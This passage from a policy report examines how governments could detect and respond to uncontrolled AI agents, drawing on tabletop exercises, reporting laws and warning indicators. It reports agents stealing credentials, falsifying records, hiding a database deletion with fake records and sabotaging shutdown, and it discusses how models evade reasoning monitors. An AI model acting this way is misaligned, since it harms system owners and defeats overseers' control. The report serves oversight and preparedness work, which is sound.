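Shutting down dangerous machines proved harder than the players first assumed. They did not know which vehicles, robots and plants were most at risk, or whether the government could organise a shutdown on that scale. Private companies, some of them abroad, make and operate most of these machines. Some players thought that any off switches would have to be physical, since compromised software might ignore a command. In the two runs that looked back at what the government could have done beforehand, players also worried about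 how putting such switches in ordinary products would affect security and civil rights.

Analysing the attacker raised a similar problem. Players observed that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, and that the government would see little of an agent's behaviour unless the owners of the affected networks shared their data. Some wanted a government team to do the analysis, and others preferred a standing arrangement with the companies. Players also wanted to understand the agent's motives so they could try to communicate with it.

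They disagreed about the role of the public. Some suggested that civilians should help as they would in wartime civil defence, perhaps by destroying machines that could hurt someone. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment that the response depended on. Nobody had a good estimate of the economic and social damage that the emergency measures would cause. The lack of an estimate matters most for the harsher counterattacks, which ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

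### How far to trust the results

Four runs are too few to show what officials usually do. RAND also slightly changed the scenario and the available options between runs to sharpen the discussion. The organisers chose government players partly for their involvement or interest in AI policy, so a real Principals Committee might know less about the subject.

Notetakers recorded what players said, and RAND analysts picked out the important points afterwards. Nobody used a model or an umpire to assess whether a recommendation would have stopped the attack, saved lives or started a war. The list of missing capabilities therefore shows what experienced people wanted under pressure. It is limited evidence of which ones would work, and the players did not have to choose between them on a budget.

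The wider series is much larger, but it does not make up for this. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours over about a year, and described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs with 119 participants of another scenario, about a virus created with the help of AI. Smith and colleagues planned further runs of Robot Insurgency in which players might have a way to attribute the attack quickly, or ready-made playbooks to criticise. Comparing groups with and without these would give much better evidence of whether they help.

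### Acting before the attacker is known

Since players could not count on quickly identifying the attacker, they looked for no-regret measures, which are steps worth taking whoever or whatever is behind an attack. They identified three: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

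These measures make sense against any attacker, but isolating a data centre cuts off every business and public service that relies on it, and officials would first have to find out which data centres to isolate. They can start planning years before a crisis at little cost, but the isolation itself is much harder to justify if the alarm turns out to be false.

A simple example shows when such measures are the best choice. The attacker is either a rival state or an uncontrolled AI agent, and the government must mobilise against the state, cooperate with it, or harden and isolate its own systems. The losses in the table are invented and have no particular unit.

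| Response | Loss if the state did it | Loss if an AI did it | Expected loss at 20% chance of AI | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against the state | 10 | 100 | 28 | 55 | 82 |
| Cooperate with the state | 60 | 20 | 52 | 40 | 28 |
| Harden and isolate systems | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The expected loss is the average of the two possible losses, weighted by how likely each attacker is. If *p* is the probability that an AI agent is responsible, the expected losses are:

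- mobilise: 10(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 10 + 90*p*
- cooperate: 60(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 60 − 40*p*
- harden: 35

Hardening is better than mobilising when 10 + 90*p* is greater than 35, so when *p* is above about 0.28. It is better than cooperating when 60 − 40*p* is greater than 35, so when *p* is below about 0.63. Between those two values, hardening is the best choice. The government should mobilise only if it is more than about 72 per cent sure that the state is guilty, because mobilising against an innocent state is the worst mistake in the table.

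Calling hardening "no-regret" is slightly generous, because in this example it is never the best response in hindsight. The loss from hardening is 25 higher than from mobilising if a state is guilty, and 15 higher than from cooperating if an AI agent is responsible. But hardening limits the loss from misjudging the attacker. Compared with the right response, wrongly cooperating adds 50 to the loss and wrongly mobilising adds 80.

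With the same numbers and even odds, the government would harden and lose 35 on average. If it could learn the attacker's identity first, it would always choose the right response and lose 10 or 20, an average of 15. Knowing the attacker's identity therefore reduces the average loss by 20, so the government should wait for attribution only if the delay would add less than that. If the agent spreads by the hour, a week's wait could easily add more.

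The result depends on the invented losses. If the loss assigned to hardening were more than about 45, hardening would not be the best choice at any probability. The example also treats the three responses as alternatives, but a real government could harden its systems on the first day and choose between mobilising and cooperating later. This makes hardening a more attractive first step than it appears in the table, as long as officials do not treat it as a substitute for finding the attacker.

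Officials would also disagree about how likely it is that the attacker is an AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which China announces a crash programme to build AGI and an American company then claims to have built it. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. The scenario involved no attack, but people with such different views could look at the same inconclusive evidence in a crisis and put the chance of an AI attacker at 20 per cent or at 80. In the example, the lower estimate would mean mobilising and the higher one would mean cooperating.

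### The Canadian exercise

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, also ran an exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The one-day workshop, held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, brought together about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe how the organisers built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. These gave 30 combinations for the year 2030, and the organisers chose five:

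1. Progress stalls, but people and companies continue to adopt AI.
2. AI becomes very capable and stops just short of AGI.
3. Two or more companies or states control superintelligent systems, which far exceed human ability at almost all cognitive tasks.
4. A single company or state controls the only superintelligence.
5. Nobody can control the superintelligence that someone has built.

Unlike RAND's players, the Canadian participants knew from the beginning what the AI system was and whether anyone controlled it, so they did not have to identify an attacker or choose a response while in doubt. Their scenario also covered years, whereas RAND's covered a week. The workshop is therefore more useful for understanding long-term preparation than the first hours of an attack.

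The group that discussed an uncontrollable superintelligence expected events to move "much faster than decision makers could make decisions". It recommended networks with no connection to the internet, stockpiles, non-digital backups and citizen defence brigades, some of it modelled on Cold War plans for life after a nuclear war. Some participants raised extreme countermeasures, or trying to find out the system's goals. The group most emphasised international agreements to prevent such a system. Cass-Beggs and da Mota are more pessimistic, and write that it is probably too late to stop a system once it can outthink humanity. RAND's players, whose attacker had spread widely but was not described as superintelligent, still looked for ways to fight back.

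In the Canadian discussions, officials' views of a system also depended on who owned it. Participants who imagined that China alone had a controllable superintelligence identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several thought the same technology would be less threatening if the United States had it, because the United States was an ally. RAND's players made a similar distinction between attackers.

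Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort their recommendations into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most or all of the futures they considered, and "necessary bets", which would matter mainly in one. RAND's players used "no regrets" for measures that work against any attacker once a crisis has begun. Both "no regrets" lists include stronger cyberdefences, making these the best-supported recommendation from the two exercises. The Canadian list also includes incident monitoring, protocols for a coordinated emergency response, and stores of essential information that would survive an internet shutdown. Emergency "kill switches" and the citizen brigades are necessary bets for the scenario of an uncontrollable superintelligence.

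The first measure on the Canadian list, encouraging the widespread adoption of reliable AI tools, is not as safe as the list's label suggests. In the second scenario, Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that adopting AI too extensively could create new weaknesses in critical systems. The measure's safety depends mostly on whether the tools are reliable, and a government may not know that until something goes wrong. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also propose starting on both lists at once and call the cost "relatively modest", but they do not estimate it.

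The exercise had little visible effect on Canada's national AI strategy, which the government published in June 2026. According to the Network for Strategic Analysis's *Policy Forum Politique* (2026), the strategy does not address security or military questions, although it calls for some sovereign capabilities. By then, more than 30 members of parliament and senators from different parties had called superintelligence a national security priority, according to a contributor to the network's forum that August.

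### Government exercises since then

Governments have continued to hold AI exercises, but those they have described publicly are mostly about people using AI. The US federal government held its first in June 2024, according to HSToday's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours on a security incident involving an AI-enabled system, mainly to practise sharing information.

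On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for an exercise set in a future Indo-Pacific crisis. In the scenario, an adversary used AI to launch continuous, adapting attacks faster than human defenders could respond, according to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. The participants had to identify existing AI tools that could help the defenders.

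Members of two US congressional committees played through a similar crisis that summer. It began with a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in 2027, followed by suspected Chinese cyberattacks on the networks that would carry American forces, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*. The House Committee on Homeland Security says that an AI agent trained on public information about American and Chinese cyber strategy simulated the attacks on railways, ports and utilities. The lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving troops would deter China or provoke it. They had a suspect from the start, whereas RAND's players had to consider whether anyone was directing the attack.

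These exercises prepare officials for a state using AI, which is the more familiar threat and a reasonable one to practise for. The espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese group in 2025 was of this kind. But officials who have only rehearsed a Chinese attack may be quicker to see one. In the worked example's terms, they would start with a low value of *p* and be more inclined to mobilise.

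In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced work to prepare the country for serious incidents involving autonomous agents. He cited the Medicare intrusion and called a breach of Britain's own cyberdefences "likely, if not inevitable", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. The government also plans a home defence exercise for 2027, Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, in which ministers and hundreds of officials will respond over several days to simulated cyberattacks and other threats. International Business Times UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* calls it the country's largest in decades. The published plans do not mention an uncontrolled AI agent, though an exercise of that size could include an attack whose origin the ministers do not know.

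OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have worked through scenarios in which an uncontrolled AI system damages power, water, banking or telecommunications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays reporting by Axios. OpenAI confirmed that it holds such exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. RAND's players expected to rely on these companies to analyse an attacking agent. If companies and governments practise separately, they will not find out how well they work together until a real attack.

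## How would a government learn of a dangerous AI system in time?

A government could first learn of a dangerous AI system from tests before its release, monitoring inside the company that built it, a legally required incident report, or signs visible to outsiders, such as odd network traffic. In the incidents of 2026, the developer or the victim usually knew first, and governments found out when one of them came forward. California, New York and the European Union have since made some incident reports compulsory, but none of their laws guarantees that a country will be warned when an AI agent has entered its systems.

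### Tests before release

The earliest warning can come from a state institute that tests a model before the public can use it. Such tests can measure a model's abilities and how often it oversteps its instructions. In the British tests of July 2026, about one run in 12 included an unsanctioned action.

The EU can also test models itself. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office can demand documents from a developer and evaluate the model if the answers fall short. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, some of them about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of released models. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the Act, also send the office a safety report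 before putting a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that early warning depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. It also warned that a model might behave differently in a test than in real use, and that once an open-source model is released, anyone can modify it with little oversight.

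They advised governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it. They asked developers and researchers to create standard, more reliable tests, and governments to improve information sharing, including by tracking computing resources.

Pre-release tests would also have come too late for most of the 2026 incidents, because the damage occurred before an institute would have examined the finished model. Earlier warning has to come from inside the laboratory.

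### Monitoring inside the developer

A developer can see which tools an agent uses, what it writes in its reasoning and which machines it contacts. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but no published account suggests that any government heard of the alert at the time.

An agent's written reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, cites research in which models left out part of their real reasoning. It adds that a model needs detailed strategies or repeated attempts to evade monitoring of its written reasoning, so such monitoring still catches a good deal.

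Laws in two American states give officials limited information about the risks of AI models that developers use internally. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from these models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes a similar duty, but the state must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. Quarterly summaries could alert officials to a growing danger, but they are far too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which agents gained administrator access within 13 hours.

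Employees could also alert a government. California protects staff who work on critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law's reporting duties are binding, so the protection also covers staff who report that their company has broken them. The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports through a secure inbox where it can ask the sender further questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). These channels matter most when a company has seen a warning sign and continued anyway.

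### Seven warning signs

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt a method called indications and warning, which American intelligence analysts developed after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. An *indicator* is a behaviour to watch for, and an *indication* is evidence that it has happened. They propose seven indicators. The last column of the table below is an inference from the signs they describe.

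| Indicator | What the AI system does | Possible signs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues unintended goals while appearing to cooperate | Missing or inconsistent reasoning records, invented explanations | Developer |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to gain access | Behaviour that varies with how susceptible the target is | Developer, users |
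| Deception | Creates false beliefs through misstatement or omission | Different outputs in tests and in real use | Developer, outside testers |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors, a return to old behaviour after a safety update | Developer |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeks access, tools or help beyond its limits | Unusual permission requests, unexpected network connections, attempts to export data | Developer, cloud companies, victims |
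| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation | Tasks completed by harmful or unintended methods | Developer, customers |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its safety training | Unlogged changes to the model | Developer |

Outsiders would struggle to see most of these warning signs. Unauthorised resource acquisition is the most useful sign for a government without access to the laboratory, because the agent has to interact with somebody else's system.

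The paper also contains a scale of warning levels:

- **Level 0:** AI systems operate normally, with no indications anywhere.
- **Level 1:** Indications appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** Incidents in real use form a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators appear together.
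- **Level 4:** Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, and there is strategic concealment and measurable harm.
- **Level 5:** Control has failed, corrective measures do not work and there is harm on a large scale.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. The attack on Hugging Face five months later would have been hard to place on the scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents stole credentials, coordinated to gain access, falsified parts of their records and harmed a real company, which fits much of Level 4. The scale assumes that tests are separate from real use, but this test reached other people's computers.

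The indicators came from four closed meetings of researchers, AI companies and policy experts, along with interviews, two exercises and published cases. In one 2025 case, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion. In an experiment, OpenAI's since-superseded o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Such cases are good evidence that the behaviours occur, but nobody has measured how often each one precedes a serious loss of control, so officials cannot yet judge how alarming a single indication is.

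### From a signal to a decision

Unauthorised resource acquisition offers a way to see how a signal could lead to a decision. Suppose a monitoring tool finds that an agent has administrator rights on a machine its task does not require. A sensible response would go through four steps:

1. The developer stops the agent and keeps its records.
2. Staff check whether anyone gave it those rights and whether other agents have them too.
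3. If nobody did, they look for stolen credentials and for contact with machines outside the company.
4. If the agent has reached an outside system, they warn its owner and, where the system is public or runs critical infrastructure, the government of that country.

Most alerts will be false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a week, and in ten of them the agent is trying to get access that nobody gave it. The monitoring tool catches 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless tasks. A follow-up check on the flagged tasks catches 90 per cent of the real cases among them and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

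| Stage | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 9 | About 1,000 | About 0.9% |
| After the follow-up check | 8.1 | About 10 | About 45% |

Acting on an alert is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *L* is the loss that acting on a real alert would prevent, and *C* is the cost of acting. To justify acting, the loss must be more than about 112 times the cost at the first alert, but only about 2.2 times the cost after the check.

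The developer can therefore stop an agent at the first alert, because interrupting a task does little harm. Warning a foreign government does more harm if the alarm is false, and the check makes that step much easier to justify. But the check also takes time, and it raises the average number of missed cases from 1 to 1.9 of the ten real ones.

The calculation treats alerts as independent. Hundreds of cooperating agents, as in the Hugging Face attack, would set off many alerts from the same test, and chance alone would rarely produce so many. Staff should consider such a cluster much stronger evidence than a single alert.

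Neither the IST scale nor current practice establishes who must act and when. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not assign specific responses to the scale's levels, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

### What developers must report

Laws in California, New York and the EU require developers to report some incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of its law in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

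| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; some deception of the developer | The same | Serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred; the same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
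| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Covered | Doubtful if the model has never been on the EU market |

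Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Deception counts only if the model subverts its developer's controls, does so outside a test meant to provoke this behaviour, and materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither law defines loss of control, although Somani and colleagues had made a shared definition their first recommendation on detection.

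The EU's reporting threshold is lower but less certain. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to BCLP. Developers then update the AI Office every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code is voluntary, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for deciding what to report.

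This uncertainty has already affected real cases. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their hacking incidents that July before the public knew. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the Commission later confirmed OpenAI had filed a report on its agents' use of the German wiki, but would not say when it had arrived. OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about another incident, known as "RubyGems", but filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* observes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

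*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Unreleased models are one likely gap, because the Act covers general-purpose models that developers place on the EU market. About 5 per cent of the agents attacking Hugging Face ran on a public model, and an attack by unreleased research models alone would be harder to bring under the Act.

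The penalties also differ in size. California fines only developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, so its maximum fine is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company it can fine. The EU's maximum fine rises with the company's size. Edwin Weijdema of the software firm Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

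### A breach in another country

The Medicare breach is a good test of these laws because an American company's agent entered a foreign government's system. OpenAI discovered the breach on about 11 August 2026 and told Australia on 10 September. The table assumes that each law applied and that the breach counted as an incident.

| Law | Latest date for a report | Where the report would have gone |
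|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 14 August | New York |
| EU Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 16 August | Brussels |
| California, 15 days | 26 August | Sacramento |

Even on these generous assumptions, no report would have gone to the Australian government. In reality, the breach probably did not meet the definition of a reportable incident in California's law, because it injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, and because no published evidence suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. New York's law uses the same definition and was not yet in force. The EU's rules might have covered this kind of cybersecurity breach if officials had judged it serious enough and accepted that the rules applied to an intrusion in Australia.

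An American office that received such a report could have passed it on, but would not have had to. California law allows the state to send reports to its legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's broader wording lets the office share reports at its discretion with "other governmental entities", which could include a foreign government. Large developers must also give New York the names of three people who will answer questions from the office and other government bodies, so an official who suspects a company's AI agent would know whom to call.

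The result might be different if lives were at risk. Both states give a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and neither limits this to American authorities. A developer whose agent had broken into a foreign water plant's computer systems could reasonably conclude that it should call that country's police or emergency services. But the laws do not clearly require this, and a company in a hurry might call only the authorities it already knows.

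All these deadlines also start when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to suspect one. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare breach, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that delay. Victims therefore need a way to notice an intrusion themselves.

### Signs visible from outside

Hugging Face detected its intruders itself, and outside researchers found the messages on the German wiki. The researchers counted 14,666 changes by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color. The site had been almost inactive before, so anyone watching it would have noticed something was wrong.

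Unusual computing use is a weaker sign for agents that still run on their developer's machines. OpenAI had authorised the test from which the agents attacked Hugging Face, and a company training frontier models routinely uses enormous computing power. The tracking that Somani and colleagues recommend would be more useful against an agent that had copied itself elsewhere, because the copies would need computers that somebody owns and pays for. A cloud company might notice an account whose use had jumped or whose owner could not explain the activity, though a fast-growing start-up's account could look much the same.

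Governments can tell network owners in advance what to look for. In 2026, agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued warnings about AI agents and AI cyberattacks. These general warnings can improve defences before an attack, but a warning that a particular agent is currently loose still has to come from someone who has seen it.

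### Response, secrecy and false alarms

A government must also be able to act on the reports it receives. OpenAI's email about Medicare took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, so a faster report would have helped only if someone had been ready to respond. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the reporting law does not let it order an AI system to be shut down. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that AI systems act faster than people can respond, and that by Level 4 a system may already be in large-scale use.

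These are good reasons to prepare a response alongside the reporting rules, but they don't justify doing without reports. Even a small team of officials could have used the two weeks between OpenAI's June alert and the attack on Hugging Face to ask why the test was still running.

Developers have reason to worry that a report will expose trade secrets, or security flaws that attackers could use. California therefore exempts incident reports from public records requests and requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing them. Even the governor and legislators may receive redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025). The public will get a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

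A developer can sensibly withhold details from the public while an agent is still active, but withholding them from a government whose network the agent has entered is much harder to defend. The government needs to know which systems the agent reached, when it reached them, and which credentials to cancel. The developer can provide all this without revealing how it trained the model.

False alarms are the more difficult problem. If developers had to report every unexpected network connection, officials would receive something like the thousand false alerts in the example above and would soon stop reading them. A threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage avoids this but would miss a break-in at a government health portal. A better rule would require developers to warn the owner of any outside system their agent entered without permission, and to alert national authorities only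 when there are signs of spread, concealment or danger to essential services. California and New York already let developers amend a report when they learn more, which makes mistakes in an early warning less serious.

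## Who would take charge, and with what powers?

If an AI agent caused an emergency, China could draw on a national plan that mentions AI, the EU could use its legal powers over AI developers, and Britain and Australia could use their general emergency laws. The United States has most of the leading developers and most of the computing power, but it relies largely on voluntary promises and laws Congress wrote for other threats. None of the five has publicly shown that it can use its powers against an uncontrolled AI agent.

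A government might have to give orders to several parties. The developer can end an agent's runs or withdraw a model, as long as the model is still on machines the developer controls. A data centre or cloud company can switch off the servers an agent is using, and network operators and victims can block its connections. Authority over one party does not bring authority over the others. When agents attacked Hugging Face, the company locked them out and OpenAI later shut down the main model, so nobody needed a government order. Legal powers matter when a company cannot or will not act, or when nobody knows which company to ask.

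The governments differ on five points: whether an emergency plan mentions AI, who leads, who may order a shutdown, whether officials have practised, and who contacts other countries.

### American plans and leaders

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to add AI to the standards, methods and equipment of incident response teams. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would revise its playbooks for cyber incidents to cover AI systems, and the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats. The plan sets no deadlines for this work. These proposals would help teams deal with AI systems that fail or come under attack, but they do not specify who would direct the response when an AI agent is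 the attacker.

The defence law for the 2026 fiscal year, which President Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff oversee the committee, which is supposed to develop policy for AI systems more advanced than any in use today and to study rivals' progress towards AGI. It advises only the Pentagon and has no authority over AI companies or in a national emergency.

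A 2016 presidential directive divided the federal response to major cyber incidents among three groups. The FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, the part of Homeland Security that is now CISA helps victims, and the intelligence agencies work out what is happening. An uncontrolled agent fits this division badly. It might be running on rented servers whose owner is neither the attacker nor an obvious victim, and cleaning up those servers would not clearly be the FBI's job or CISA's.

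On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the federal personnel office. Carter's (2026) *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Neither list includes the head of Homeland Security or the State Department, the departments that would normally help victims and talk to foreign governments.

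El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the announcement did not explain what authority the group would have. The group's stated job is to coordinate federal policy, keep America ahead in AI, and deal with consumers, religious groups, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Clayton's intelligence agencies could help a great deal with attribution, but the announcement does not put him in command of a response.

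The Force may still produce a plan. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that the Force has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. It will also examine how companies report AI breaches and how agencies could respond better under existing law. The 120 days end on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

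Its name comes from the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications where the law allows. Officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The change could cause confusion in a crisis, because readers of a warning that used the new term would not know whether they faced a superintelligence in the researchers' sense or an ordinary chatbot.

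### What the president could order

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president emergency power over communications. After proclaiming a national emergency, the president may close radio stations. Congress extended the power to wire communications in 1942, but only for a war or a threat of war. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether these provisions cover the internet, and a data centre is even harder to describe as a communications station. The president might also struggle to show that an attack by an uncontrolled agent amounted to a threat of war, because the agent is not a country.

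The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions that involve foreign countries or nationals. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The act could help stop a foreign group from renting American servers for its agents. It would be much less useful against an American company's agent that had escaped inside the United States, where most frontier developers work.

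A reported June 2026 limit on foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models controls who may use them. Such a limit can keep a dangerous tool away from rivals and criminals, but it does not restrain an agent that acts without a user.

American investigators have more practice with court warrants. In 2021 the FBI obtained a court's permission to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States, in many cases before it had notified the owners. It has since used similar orders against other malicious software. These operations are the closest the United States has to a tested power to remove an uncontrolled agent from other people's machines. But the FBI knew exactly which files to delete, and the files did not move or change while it was deleting them. A warrant also does not cover machines abroad that belong to people in other countries.

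In practice, the president would probably call the companies and ask for help. They have strong commercial reasons to agree, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped tests voluntarily. Asking works less well when dozens of small hosting companies are involved, or when a company disputes that its agent is to blame.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an overview by a law firm. Each company agreed to:

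- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the results and see that the company fixes any problems.

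The promise about hacking directly addresses that summer's incidents, and the second, third and fourth steps could have helped. If an internal team had had the power to overrule the OpenAI staff who let the test continue after the June alert, it might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

However, the accord does very little to prepare for an emergency. None of its four steps requires a company to tell a government about an incident or to stop a model when officials ask. The companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard notes that the accord does not specify a common testing method. It creates no new legal requirements, although Trump calls it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

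The accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology changes, according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In June the president had also ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring. Neither the accord nor this arrangement gives officials a power they could use against an unwilling company.

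Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, although some industry leaders have asked for it, El Cronista reports. He has repeatedly dismissed warnings about the technology as a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to Hindustan Times. He also presents AI as a contest that America must win, an argument Clayton made more soberly when he told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

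The fear of falling behind is a serious objection to rules that would delay every new model, but a much weaker one to an emergency power, which would affect developers little until someone used it. Clayton has cited finance as an example because the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission developed risk models with the industry. Those regulators can also compel banks and brokers to obey them, while no American agency has comparable authority over frontier developers.

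### China

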